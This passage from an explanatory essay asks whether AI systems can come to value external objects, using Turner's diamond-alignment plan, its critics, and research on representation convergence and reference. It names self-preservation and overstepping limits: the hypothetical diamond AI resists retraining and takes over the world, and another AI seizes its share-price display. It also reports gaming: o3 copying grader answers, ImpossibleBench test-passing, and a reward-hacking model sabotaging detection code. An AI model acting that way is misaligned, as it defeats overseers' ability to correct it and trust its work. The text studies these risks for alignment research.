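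Q Home replied that the proposal avoids such extrapolation. The AI would draw a box around everything that people might care about and leave the contents alone, without knowing exactly which of them are human values. This is a more modest aim, but the AI would still have to put the box in the right place. Q Home also suggested counting the machinery behind taste as part of a person's ability to comprehend. That would protect the principle from Manheim's example but make the search harder, because the search relies on a few simple properties, such as slow and continuous movement, to identify what people can comprehend. Those properties may not be enough if comprehension includes whatever a brain does when it finds a soup delicious. Q Home recognises the difficulty but expects that an AI could respect human values without knowing much about this machinery.

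Q Home thought the disagreement might have come from the fact that people can care about diamonds without knowing what they are made of. Q Home's principle allows for this, because it defines comprehending a thing as following how it behaves under normal circumstances. In this sense, a caveman comprehends the cloud of atoms that is his spear, though he knows nothing about atoms. This fits the earlier evidence that people keep their everyday picture of the world when they learn new physics. But a powerful AI could create circumstances far from normal, where Manheim's worry about extrapolation applies to spears as well as soup.

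### What a formal version would need

The idea is not yet a mathematical theory. Q Home does conceptual research, reports having no mathematical or programming skills, and says the claims must be formalized before they can be proved. Formalizing them would require at least a measure of complexity that works for different types of model and a way to identify the same diamond in two such models.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a commenter, suggested the Kolmogorov structure function, which measures how narrowly a program of limited complexity can pin down a piece of data. Q Home thought it might provide the measure of complexity but not the connection between models. Given a long video of dogs, it would compare programs by the sets of videos they generate. It wouldn't identify which clouds of atoms inside one of those programs correspond to the dogs.

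The connection may also fail between one stage and the next. One prize-winning proposal in the Alignment Research Center's contest was to train a series of gradually more complex predictors, each with its own reporting system, and keep the differences between successive reporting systems simple. The organisation's counterexample uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. One predictor might calculate every cell, while another tracks the moving patterns called gliders, and there may be no method halfway between them. A predictor that uses the second method even slightly needs a whole new translation.

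Q Home thinks the principle could exclude such jumps, because human values develop gradually from simpler to more complicated ones, which should leave no large gaps in the ordering. The support for this is largely introspective. Q Home also doesn't know how to apply the idea directly to neural networks, which learn their concepts without a language that anyone designed.

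## Whether the human way of acquiring values would work in an artificial learner

Turner has proposed a way to make a neural network value diamonds without anyone having to search its world model. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, which he published in October 2022, describes a scenario in which fairly ordinary training methods produce an AI that makes a great deal of diamond. The AI comes to value diamonds much as a child, according to shard theory, comes to love a dog.

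Turner only wanted to know whether training could make an AI value diamonds and not some poor substitute. His story wasn't about safety, so he didn't mind if the AI in it killed everyone. He was defending the general shape of the plan. He invented the details, expected many to be wrong, and thought language models were a likelier route to AGI than the robot in his story.

### A robot raised on diamonds

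The designers begin by training a large network to predict text, images and other data that feature diamonds more often than usual. The network should form a concept of diamond because having one helps it predict. The designers assume that the network's concept will be much like ours.

That assumption now looks like the safest in the plan. A commenter on *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, a critique by Nate Soares of MIRI, pointed out that GPT-4 could already describe a diamond's crystal structure, uses and price. The commenter thought this knowledge would help identify diamonds even if the AI also had a very different world model, because so many facts connect diamonds to carbon, jewellery and everything else that only one thing in the other model could fit them all. But the commenter accepted that knowing what diamonds are wouldn't make an AI want them.

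Next, the network learns to control a robot by imitating people in simulations, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. The plan depends on these skills carrying over from the simulation to a real room. It also helps if the network learns why those people walk towards diamonds, so that its concept of diamond already has some influence on where the robot goes.

The designers then reward the robot for approaching real diamonds and penalise it for approaching other things. In the earlier example of the child, reward alone couldn't determine whether she valued the dog or its look, because the two nearly always appeared together. Turner's designers can deliberately separate the diamond from its look by swapping in objects like these.

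| Object | Reward for approaching | "Diamond" | "Gem" | "Shiny" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Positive | Active | Active | Active |
| Sapphire | Negative | Inactive | Active | Active |
| Glass bead | Negative | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| Five chairs | Negative | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

Of the three concepts, only "diamond" is active exactly when approaching brings a reward, so its connection to approaching should grow the most. Turner imagined between 50 and 1,000 such trials. The designers could also look inside the network to check which concepts each object activates. Another researcher, Charles Foster, suggested putting a label that reads "diamond" under the stone, to activate the concept more strongly. (The robot might of course come to love labels.)

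At this point the robot must not understand that anyone is training it. If it did, it could approach diamonds only to stop the designers from changing what it really wanted. Turner thinks that this early in training, the robot will just react to what it sees.

Nobody in the story has to define diamond. The robot moves more readily towards things that fit its concept of diamond well, so it should later prefer futures full of typical diamonds. It can make plenty of diamond even if it remains unclear whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts.

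The robot then gets harder tasks, such as winning simulated chess games or finding its way through mazes to reach a diamond. The diamond shard should become the strongest, because diamonds come before every reward and chess comes before only some. The designers also offer the robot choices such as two diamonds for certain or a 50% chance of five. They reward it for choosing the gamble, which yields 2.5 diamonds on average, to make it want more diamonds and not just a few.

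The plan assumes that the AI will keep using its old concept of diamond as its world model improves, instead of replacing it with something stranger. Turner thinks it will, because every reward the concept helps to earn strengthens its influence. One commenter found this plausible but worried that nothing would stop the concept from drifting until the AI was clever enough to want to stop it.

In the last stage, the AI understands its own training and realises that further training might weaken its interest in diamonds. If it mainly wants diamonds, it will reject any plan it expects to do this. It can, for example, test changes on a copy of itself and restore a backup if something goes wrong. It then takes over the world, which removes its rivals and gives it time to improve itself carefully. By now it also has shards for power, games, reward and human approval, and Turner expects it to eventually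 merge all its shards into one consistent set of goals that gives diamonds a lot of weight.

This works only if diamonds are already the AI's main motive when it starts to manage its own values, and if it can predict how a change will affect those values. Turner also left open a question about ontological shift. The AI has learned to value being near diamonds while believing that it is a robot. If it discovers that it is a program running on a server farm, it isn't obvious what being near a diamond would mean.

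### Making some diamond and making as much as possible

Soares doubted that the plan would produce a general intelligence. In his view, a robot rewarded only for reaching diamonds never learns to think, while one that has to think to get its rewards will also acquire goals such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently. Turner replied that chess and mazes do require thought, and agreed that the AI would have other goals besides diamonds. He expected the AI to copy human skills and then, through reinforcement learning, combine them better than humans do. Simple formulas often beat human experts in a similar way, because experts notice the right facts but weight them wrongly.

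Soares also expected the robot to pick up goals that correlate with diamonds in training, such as glittering things, stones cut in certain styles, or being close to diamonds. Turner asked why the robot would value these instead of diamonds, rather than valuing both. But he agreed that the diamond shard might fail to form properly, and called this one of the most likely ways for the plan to fail.

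Extra goals do little harm while the AI is weak, because a cut diamond satisfies all of them at once. A very powerful AI might find more efficient ways to satisfy each one. Suppose it values a unit of diamond and a unit of glitter equally, and can turn a ton of material into either one unit of diamond, which also provides one unit of glitter, or glass that provides ten units of glitter. If the two values add up, the ton is worth 2 as diamond and 10 as glass, so the AI makes only glass. Even with a diamond shard, then, the AI could produce the kind of outcome Soares predicted, a universe full of something that isn't diamond.

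Turner couldn't see why the diamond shard would allow it. He expected an AI's shards to bargain and divide up resources, for example by using one kind of comet for diamonds and another for staples. The same example can support his view if each extra unit of something adds less value than the one before. If the AI scores diamond and glitter by the square roots of their amounts, it gets the highest score by turning a ninth of its material into diamond.

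An AI that turned a ninth of a planet into diamond would satisfy Turner but not Soares, because a diamond maximizer would use the whole planet. Soares wrote that the challenge had never been to build an AI that makes a decent amount of diamond while spending most of its resources on other things. MIRI had wanted a method that would definitely make an AI optimise one simple quantity, even if the method worked only in theory and with unlimited computing power. Finding one would have taught researchers something about how to give a mind any goal.

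Turner hadn't claimed to meet that challenge, and thought MIRI had been wrong to set it. He considered a pure maximizer extremely hard to build and unlike anything training naturally produces. He also thought that imagining unlimited computing power makes researchers think of an AI that searches every possible plan for the best one, a design he thought nearly impossible to align. When it came to whether his plan taught anyone anything, he compared it to the advice to use deep learning for computer vision, which is good advice even though it doesn't explain how the resulting network will work.

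Another participant in the wider debate observed that nobody has demonstrated a real system that robustly maximizes any fixed quantity, even one that nobody chose. This supports Turner's view that maximizers are a strange thing to aim for, but it doesn't show that an AI with many goals will keep the one its designers care about.

Soares's deeper worry was that it is hard to predict how someone will resolve an inconsistency in their values. People find it almost impossible to kill a hundred thousand others one after another, but someone can drop a nuclear bomb. A person who notices this inconsistency might decide to care about distant strangers as if they were in the room, or might decide that the people in the room matter less than they had thought. The stronger feeling doesn't always win. For example, someone who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it may,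 on reflection, side with the unease.

Turner answered that strong enjoyment is still some evidence that a value will last. He thought mockery loses because it directly conflicts with kindness, whereas a wish for diamonds and a wish for staples only compete for materials. A commenter thought the shards most involved in reflection would survive, such as those for doing science or gaining power. He gave the example of his urge to eat ice cream whenever he sees it, which he plans around and which isn't involved in the planning. A diamond shard that began as a habit of approaching stones might end up in the same position.

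Soares later explained that he meant the diamond challenge to get researchers to think about building a mind that has a clear goal from the start. He expects the first powerful AIs to be a tangle of parts, with no single slot where designers could put the right goal, though some people had thought he expected every AI to have one. He expects these AIs' eventual goals to depend on how they sort out their own conflicts. By the time one of them has turned itself into something with a clear goal, he thinks, it won't let anyone change that goal.

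Turner and Soares both expect training to produce an untidy mixture of motives, but Turner thinks designers can influence the mixture enough to predict roughly what will come out of it, and Soares thinks they can't. A discussion of the later essay gives an example in which even a single motive has no obvious outcome. An AI that likes making water learns that water can contain ordinary hydrogen or a heavier kind. What it does next could matter a good deal to someone who wants drinking water. It might keep undoing its own work as it switches between the two, make only heavy water from then on, or put 90% of its effort into one and 10% into the other.

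### Rewarding a convincing fake

Turner's plan allows for some mistakes in handing out rewards. If a designer gives a reward by mistake while the robot is beside a wall, the robot may acquire a weak habit of turning around near walls. Turner thinks more mistakes would only weaken the diamond shard gradually.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that people's mistakes aren't random. People will reward the AI for approaching a fake good enough to fool them, so the concept "passes for a diamond" fits the rewards better than "diamond" does. The AI probably has that concept already, since good fakes and real stones turn up in the same kinds of jewellery.

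How much this matters depends on how strongly training favours the concept that fits better. Suppose the designers give 1,000 rewards, ten of them mistakenly for convincing fakes. "Diamond" fits 990 of the rewards, and "passes for a diamond" fits all 1,000. If a concept's influence is proportional to the number of rewards it fits, the two have almost equal influence. But if each additional fit doubles a concept's influence, "passes for a diamond" ends up 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as influential as "diamond". Wentworth expected something like the doubling, and Turner expected something closer to the proportional rule.

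Turner conceded that the doubling would probably ruin his particular plan even if the designers made no mistakes, but he thought a better schedule of rewards might solve the problem. Wentworth later said that the exact rule wasn't essential to his argument, because very long training could have the same effect, or the stronger of two shards might win every decision.

Pope doubted that an AI would work out how people hand out rewards, since humans didn't discover their own reward circuitry by noticing when they felt good, and for a long time blamed natural disasters on angry gods. Wentworth answered that the AI would only need to understand some simple pattern in people's mistakes, not the whole process. Pope also expected the AI to end up with many overlapping ideas of a diamond, so it might prefer cut and polished stones to a plain slab but still value both. This did little to reassure Wentworth,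 because anything that wrongly fits one of those ideas will probably fit most of the others.

For diamonds, Turner's designers have a fairly good answer to Wentworth's objection. They put the objects in the room themselves, so they can have every stone tested in a laboratory first rather than judging by eye. Wentworth granted that a set of trials without mistakes might be feasible for diamonds. His main concern was human values, for which no laboratory test can show whether an outcome was really good or only looked good. His objection is therefore stronger against reusing the plan for something important than against the plan itself.

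He also noticed that the plan rewards the robot for going near diamonds, which might only make it want to be near them. He suggested rewarding it whenever the total amount of diamond increased. Turner was happy to add rewards for making diamonds but doubted that the plan needed them, since he himself wants humanity to surround a star with machines that collect its energy and has never been rewarded for doing that.

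Even a concept learned without mistakes may have odd flaws. In Turner's example, an AI's concept of diamond also responds very strongly to diamond-shaped patches of bacteria on the third Tuesday of the year. He argued that an AI that understood this wouldn't start growing bacteria, because it would predict that the plan leads to no diamonds. Similarly, someone who wants to spend time with friends doesn't look for a daydream so vivid that they would mistake it for company. A commenter asked how to tell this kind of self-deception from thinking harder. A person who thinks for years about how best to help others may reach a conclusion that their younger self would have called a trick. Turner was confident that the two differ, but he hadn't yet found a general rule for telling them apart.

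### Good enough for people

The plan assumes that an AI's values would form in roughly the way a person's do. Critics have pointed out several differences between people and machines, but none of these affects the weakest of the four conclusions, that a mind can value something outside itself, because one person who does so is enough to establish it.

One critic thought that humans use the crudest solution that works often enough, while alignment needs one that never fails. He suspected that humans are the easy case, and that the same solution might not work in a mind that represents the world very differently. Turner asked how the critic knew that the human solution was crude. Turner also wasn't sure that it made sense to demand a solution without weak points, because he thought the demand came partly from not understanding how alignment works.

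Pope saw the differences between people as grounds for optimism. Picking the kindest person out of a thousand takes only about as much selection as ten yes-or-no choices, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. If so little selection makes such a difference, the process that produces kindness could presumably be improved. This is a reasonable guess about people in ordinary circumstances, but the kindest person would be chosen for how they behave now, which might reveal little about how they would behave if nobody could stop them.

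This difference weakens the conclusion that some process reliably makes minds care about external things, since "reliably" could mean nineteen times out of twenty. It weakens the conclusion about very powerful AI more, because a failure rate that is tolerable among children may be disastrous in a system that can't be switched off.

### Power over others and over oneself

Most people live among others of about equal strength. A critic of Turner and Pope suspected that this explains a good deal of human kindness, and didn't expect kindness from someone who had learned from birth that they could end any quarrel by destroying the other side. Laws and social disapproval also restrain people. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note that such norms and institutions don't restrain AI systems.

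Supporters of the human example pointed to parents, who have enormous power over a baby and usually love it anyway, and to people who care about animals that can do nothing for them in return. The critic argued that kindness to the weak could instead come from self-interest. Anyone may fall ill, so the healthy have a selfish reason to support a rule that everyone matters equally, and the rule then extends to people who were never strong. An AI that never expected to be weak would lack that reason.

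Turner objected that the critic was arguing by analogy and had not shown how power changes anyone's values. That is fair, but the example of parents has the same weakness until someone explains how parental love works and whether an AI could have it. Differences in power mainly cast doubt on whether the method would work in a very powerful AI, and they are no obstacle to building a weak machine that cares about diamonds.

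An AI may also have far more power over itself than people have over themselves. One commenter argued that human values aren't especially stable and only seem so because people can't rewrite their own minds. He imagined an AI that runs a company and gets its reward from the share price. While it is weak, it makes the company more valuable, but once it is strong enough, it takes control of the display that shows the price. He compared this to contraception, which lets people enjoy sex without having children.

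Turner imagined pills that could change his values in any way he liked, and asked whether he would take one that he knew would make him want something he now considers worthless. Presumably he would not, and an AI that cared about diamonds would refuse such a pill too. But the argument works only if the AI understands the pills and already cares about the right thing. If it cares about the share display instead, it will protect that value just as carefully, for the same reason.

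The desire for children is a rough test of what happens to an old motive when people become more capable. In the comments on Soares's critique, one person asked whether humans would stop having children as they grew smarter and more powerful. Another replied that richer and better educated people tend to have fewer, and that a population eventually dies out if couples average fewer than about two. The first person answered that some people still want large families despite contraception and interesting careers. Both can be right, because more power has weakened the motive in many people without removing it from everyone. This is a discouraging precedent for a designer who gets only one AI, since the motive might weaken in that one.

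### Many attempts and unknown rewards

Engineers can't go through as many failures as evolution did, but they can choose what to select for. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* compares AI training to dog breeding, in which people selected dogs that behaved as they wanted in the places where the dogs lived. Breeding took far less time than evolution, but breeders started with an animal that already had social instincts, and dogs never became more intelligent than their breeders.

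Engineers can also practise on weak systems. One commenter suggested building a million small AIs with slightly different rewards, trying to make them care about diamonds, bananas or chairs, and seeing what worked. Turner expected the early stages of his plan to be the easiest to study this way, because they happen long before the AI is dangerous. Pope had shown him a study in which neural networks of different designs learned to classify the same images in much the same order, so small networks may be a fair guide to the early training of large ones.

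It's less clear how anyone would test the last stage, in which the AI takes charge of its own values. The commenter with the million AIs worried that the ones that seemed best might only be the best liars. Another critic was willing to believe that values form robustly enough for most design choices to turn out fine, but asked how anyone could know that beforehand. The shortage of safe attempts therefore threatens the conclusion that engineers can copy the process, and threatens the conclusion about very powerful AI even more.

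Nobody has a complete list of the rewards that the human brain uses. A child's genes supply them, and her parents can't change them. If the child loves her dog partly because an inborn circuit responds to signs of happiness, a designer who leaves that circuit out may get something more like her fondness for pizza. Turner's plan avoids this problem by using different rewards for a simpler goal. Designers can revise those rewards at any time, which parents can't do, but the plan copies only the way human values form, not the rewards that form them. If human values depend mostly on those rewards, engineers can't yet copy the process, even if children show that it exists.

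A critic of Turner's made a related distinction between predicting what a mind will value and controlling it. People predictably come to care about dogs, children and tasty food, and seldom about door hinges, which shows a regular connection between how a mind develops and what it values. But a designer needs to be able to steer that connection, towards door hinges if necessary. Parents can choose among things children tend to love, such as a puppy or a kitten, but nobody has tried very hard to raise a child to love something as unusual as a door hinge.

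### What birds did for aeroplanes

Turner thought that his opponents' arguments often proved too much. If an AI couldn't have human-like care because evolution hadn't shaped it, then by the same reasoning aeroplanes couldn't fly. Pope argued similarly that human care often failing under great power doesn't show that every mechanism based on it would fail too, since an aeroplane can lift much more than a bird.

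The history of flight supports their case less than it seems to. About forty years after the first flight, Orville Wright contradicted his brother Wilbur's account of learning from birds, saying that the brothers had got no useful ideas from them. Wilbur's account is believable, because many of their rivals imagined a flying machine as a kind of ship that would stay level and steer with a rudder, and watching a bird turn might have corrected them. A sceptic replied that anyone who understands momentum can see that pushing air down holds a wing up. The sceptic thought birds were so complicated that studying them closely might only have delayed the aeroplane.

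People show that a mind can care about real objects, much as birds showed that something heavier than air can fly. The comparison gives much less support to the claim that engineers can scale up the mechanism. The Wrights could measure the lift of a small wing in a wind tunnel and calculate what a bigger one would do, and they could soon tell if an aeroplane couldn't fly. Nobody has an equation for what happens to a value when its owner becomes a thousand times more powerful, and an AI that wants convincing fake diamonds may behave exactly like one that wants real diamonds until it can make either.

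## What trained networks show about goals and external objects

Turner's plan for a diamond-loving robot assumes that a network will form a concept of diamond much like ours, and that rewards will attach a goal to that concept. Researchers can test both assumptions on existing networks by looking inside them and changing what they find, which they mostly can't do with a child.

### Shared concepts

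In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues suggested that as neural networks grow and learn from more data, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if one has seen only text and another only pictures. If so, a designer searching a new AI's world model for diamonds would have a good idea of what to look for.

Much of their evidence came from 1,024 pictures with captions. A vision model turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model did the same with each caption. For each item, the researchers found the *k* most similar items according to each model, usually with *k* = 10, and calculated

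overlap = (neighbours that both models chose) / *k*

If three of the ten pictures nearest to a photograph of a bridge had captions among the ten nearest to the bridge's caption, the overlap for that item would be 0.3. Chance would give about 0.01. More capable language models overlapped more with vision models, which looked like convergence.

Part of the trend turned out to come from the size of the networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some other measures, which compare the whole layout of the items at once, give higher scores to networks that use longer lists of numbers, even when the networks have nothing in common. Deeper networks also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer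 belonged to the pictures, and noted the score *τ* that only about 5% of shuffles exceeded. They then rescaled the real score *s*:

corrected score = (*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*), or 0 if *s* is below *τ*

In an invented example, a small model scores 0.30 with a *τ* of 0.25, and a large one scores 0.45 with a *τ* of 0.41. Both corrected scores are about 0.07, although the raw scores make the large model seem much closer to the vision model.

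Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between a language model's ability and one score comparing whole layouts fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation between ability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks' representations are becoming more alike in which things are near each other, but not in how far apart things are.

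Even the agreement about neighbours may be rather coarse. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle, and two models can agree on it because the collection has no closer match. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items. The overlap between a vision model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still overlapped by 0.35 to 0.62. With more cars in the collection, the nearest neighbour in a vision model might be a car photographed from the same angle, and in a language model it might be a caption about the same make.

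When the researchers set the neighbourhood at 1% of all items, so that it grew with the collection, the overlap held steady, so the models do share broad categories. Longer captions improved agreement until they reached 100 to 250 words, where it levelled off well below the agreement between two vision models. The designer of a diamond maximizer could therefore probably find the region of gems, but would also need the fine distinction between diamond and good glass.

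Researchers still disagree about how much networks' representations converge. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction for picking the best pair of layers can itself remove signs of agreement about the whole layout, so whether networks agree at that level is still an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds agreement about relations at both small and large scales, but less of it when distances must match more exactly. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models converge on subtle distinctions that match people's judgements. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random, untrained connections scored 0.864 on one similarity measure, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Some of the similarity therefore comes from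 the networks' shared design rather than from the world.

People can make sense of most of the features that vision models share most widely, so the models don't seem to be agreeing on concepts that no person has. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) broke down the representations of 162 vision models into 50 features each, using 22,248 photographs of everyday objects. They measured how consistently each feature appeared in the other models and asked people to look at the photographs that activated it most. People couldn't make sense of 4% of the most shared features, compared with 78% of the least shared. About 80% of the most shared features grouped objects by kind, such as animals or food, or by both kind and appearance.

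The shared features also predicted human choices somewhat better. When people picked the odd one out of three objects, the more widely shared half of a model's features predicted their choice 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people built most of these models for tasks that people find useful. We therefore can't infer from them what a mind with very different tasks would notice.

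One test involves moving a concept from one network to another. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) found, for each word, the direction of change in a network's internal state that most increases the network's tendency to produce that word. They then looked for a rotation that would line up these directions in a language model with the corresponding ones in Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. A rotation preserves the angles between directions, so it can work only if the directions have roughly the same arrangement in both networks.

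They fitted the rotation on 1,446 words, excluding the ones they wanted to test. Then they took the direction for "elephant" minus the direction for "dog" from a model trained only on text, rotated it, and added it to Qwen3-VL's representation of a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL then identified the animal as an elephant. When they changed the representation of only one half of a picture containing two dogs, Qwen3-VL named the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests, compared with 0.05% when they changed nothing.

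Qwen3-VL was trained on pictures paired with text, which might explain why the two matched. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 image classifiers trained without text, whose categories were labelled only by number. The rotated directions still pushed the classifiers towards the right category, but with only 23% of the effect of the classifiers' own directions, and about two-thirds of that effect also went to related categories. Some vision models trained without any categories showed no alignment on this measure.

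These results make it slightly more plausible that engineers could build something like the human process, which is the fifth step of the argument from human care. If a learner's concepts are roughly like ours, rewards have something suitable to attach to. The results also suggest a partial answer to the unknown representation problem, because a designer could use a network that people understand to find the concept "diamond" in one that they don't. This method is most likely to fail where the second network has concepts that the first lacks.

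### Whether a model's words refer to anything

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that when two networks converge on the same concept, their agreement doesn't settle what the concept is about. For example, two networks trained on photographs in which glass often passed for diamond might agree perfectly on a concept that covers both.

Philosophers have mostly discussed the question for language models in terms of words. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. In one, ants crawling through sand happen to trace it out. In the other, a logic student called Luke, who has read one inaccurate line about the mathematician Peano, sends it in a text message. Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing.

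Luke knows nothing true about Peano that would pick him out, so his knowledge can't explain the difference. As in Kripke's account of names, Luke's word refers to Peano because other people's use of it leads back to Peano. A language model also gets its words from people whose use of them leads back to the world, so Mandelkern and Linzen think its words may refer too, even if it has never seen or touched anything. They don't claim to have proved this, since it depends on whether a model counts as part of the community that uses the words. They also leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything.

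Reference of this kind doesn't require much of a model. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that even an n-gram model produces meaningful text. Such a model chooses each word by counting which words usually followed the previous few in its training text. Its word "dog" may refer to dogs, but hardly anyone would think the model cares about them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, set a higher standard for when a network's internal state is about something. The state must carry information about that thing, and its history must have given it the function of doing so. A fuel gauge meets a similar standard because the fuel moves the needle and somebody installed the gauge for that purpose. Language models meet the first condition indirectly, since the world affects what people write. Training a model to predict the next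 word does not meet the second, because success depends only on other words. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training on human feedback can meet it, because if people reward a model for true answers, its success depends on how things are in the world.

Their argument surprisingly implies that a model trained only on text may represent the world, while one trained to match pictures with captions may not. Training on pictures doesn't give a network the function of representing the world accurately.

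However, raters reward answers they believe to be true, so Wentworth's objection to Turner's plan applies here too. It isn't obvious whether training has taught the model to give true answers or answers that seem true to the raters.

Other philosophers reject the approach or want to add to it. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues that the problem remains unsolved. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, hold that words need a speaker's intentions to have meaning. When someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, their intention determines whether they mean the animal or the sports equipment. If a language model has no intentions, they argue, nothing determines which it means. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, takes a middle position. To judge whether another person means Paris in France or Paris in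 Texas, we watch how they use the name, answer questions and accept corrections. Models can do many of these things, so Rhee allows them a secondary kind of reference, inherited from human language.

This dispute concerns whether the second step, that people can care about things without knowing what they are made of, also holds for machines. Luke's example suggests that people, and perhaps machines, can refer to an object without knowing its nature. It has little to do with motives, because a model whose word "diamond" refers to exactly the right stones could still work towards a convincing picture of them rather than the stones themselves.

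### Coins, cheese and test scores

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues ran the standard early experiment on what trained agents pursue. They trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents often ran straight past it to the end. They still avoided the obstacles skilfully, so they hadn't lost the ability to play.

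Reward didn't separate the coin from the end of the level, just as it didn't separate the child's dog from its look. The agents became much more likely to get the coin when the researchers placed it randomly in even a small percentage of the training levels. This gives some support to Turner's idea of mixing sapphires and glass beads with the diamonds, provided the designers know in advance which things to separate.

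The experiment fits neither side of the original dispute well. Yudkowsky expected training to aim agents only at fairly shallow functions of reward and sensory input, and an agent that runs to the right may have learned nothing deeper than that. But it keeps running right even when doing so brings no reward, which is consistent with Turner's view that an agent trained by reward needn't seek reward. The designers failed at the hardest of Turner's three feats, which was making an agent care about something they had chosen.

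In 2023 Turner and several colleagues looked inside a related network, which controlled a mouse in a maze. In training, the cheese had always been near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner, and was more likely to choose the cheese if it was close. The researchers found 11 channels, out of 128 in one layer, that tracked the cheese's location. By changing a single number in one of these channels, they could often draw the mouse towards another part of the maze without retraining the network.

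This looks like two shards, one for cheese and one for the corner, whose strength depends on the situation. It is also a little evidence that researchers can understand a learned goal well enough to redirect it, which the fifth step needs. But the network's input was an image of the whole maze from above, and the cheese was just a patch of pixels in it. Since there was no cheese behind the pixels, the experiment couldn't show whether a network would prefer an object to its image.

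Language models that write programs provide a closer test, because a program can pass its tests without doing its job. In 2025 Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini published *ImpossibleBench*, a set of programming tasks in which the tests contradict the instructions. A model that follows the instructions must fail, so a pass means the model satisfied the tests instead of the instructions. The choice between the two resembles the choice between the kind button and the cruel one. In one version, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about three-quarters of the time.

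Models may do this even when they understand the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated on several research tasks. When asked to write a faster program, for instance, it found and returned the answer that the grading software had already calculated. METR later asked o3 ten times whether the user would want this sort of behaviour, and it answered no every time. So a model can represent the difference between the task and the score and still pursue the score. The commenters below the Arbital entry had hoped that an AI's ability to learn concepts would solve most of the problem, but for o3 it evidently didn't.

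In the Anthropic study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with rewards on real programming tasks that allowed such cheating. One trick was to make a program exit with the signal for success before any test had run. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

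When the researchers instead told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as much, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Cheating earned the same rewards in both versions, so rewards alone can't explain what the model learned. This fits Turner's account, in which reward strengthens whatever thinking led to the action. That thinking may have been closer to "break the rules" under the original prompt and to "do as the prompt allows" under the new one. The result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to shape a machine's values through training, but it also means that a designer has to know what a model was thinking when it was rewarded.

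Training that rewards high scores can evidently teach a model to game the grading, but this behaviour doesn't directly reveal a terminal value. A model that edits its own tests might want reward, want the tests to pass, or have a habit of editing tests when it gets stuck. It might also believe that the user cares about the tests passing. Psychologists separate some of these explanations in rats by devaluing the outcome, for example by letting a rat eat its fill of food pellets and seeing whether it still works for them. A researcher could similarly tell the model that nobody will count the score and see whether it still cheats. If it stops, it was probably not acting from habit. But the announcement also changes what the model is likely to think the user wants, so the result is harder to interpret than it is with rats.

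Cheating on one kind of task doesn't rule out caring about something else, just as a student who copies an essay to get a good mark may still love his sister. The evidence is more damaging to the claim that engineers can reliably choose what a model cares about. The engineers wanted working programs and had every reason to get this right, but they often got code that only passed the tests. This matters most for very capable AI, because a stronger model can find ways to raise the score that its designers never thought of.

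### Finding and placing a concept

In the maze network, Turner's group had to search for the cheese after training had finished. *Gradient routing* lets designers choose the place beforehand. In ordinary training, each example changes connections throughout the network. As *Gradient Routing* (2024) explains, the method multiplies these changes by a mask that depends on the example. In a simplified form, example *i* changes connection *e* by

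change in θ*e* = −η × *m*(*e*, *i*) × *g*(*e*, *i*)

Here *g* is the slope of the error with respect to that connection, η is the step size and *m* is the mask, which is usually 1 or 0. Designers could put what a network learns about diamonds into one region by setting *m* to 1 inside it and 0 outside it for every example about diamonds. Other examples could update the whole network as usual.

*Gradient Routing* first tested its method on a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits, and got one half of the network's code to represent 0 to 4 and the other half 5 to 9. The researchers also trained an agent in a small grid world that contained a diamond and a ghost. In some training runs, but not all, overseers could check which of the two the agent had reached. The researchers used those runs to separate the part of the agent that headed for diamonds from the part that headed for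 ghosts, and could then steer the agent by favouring the diamond part.

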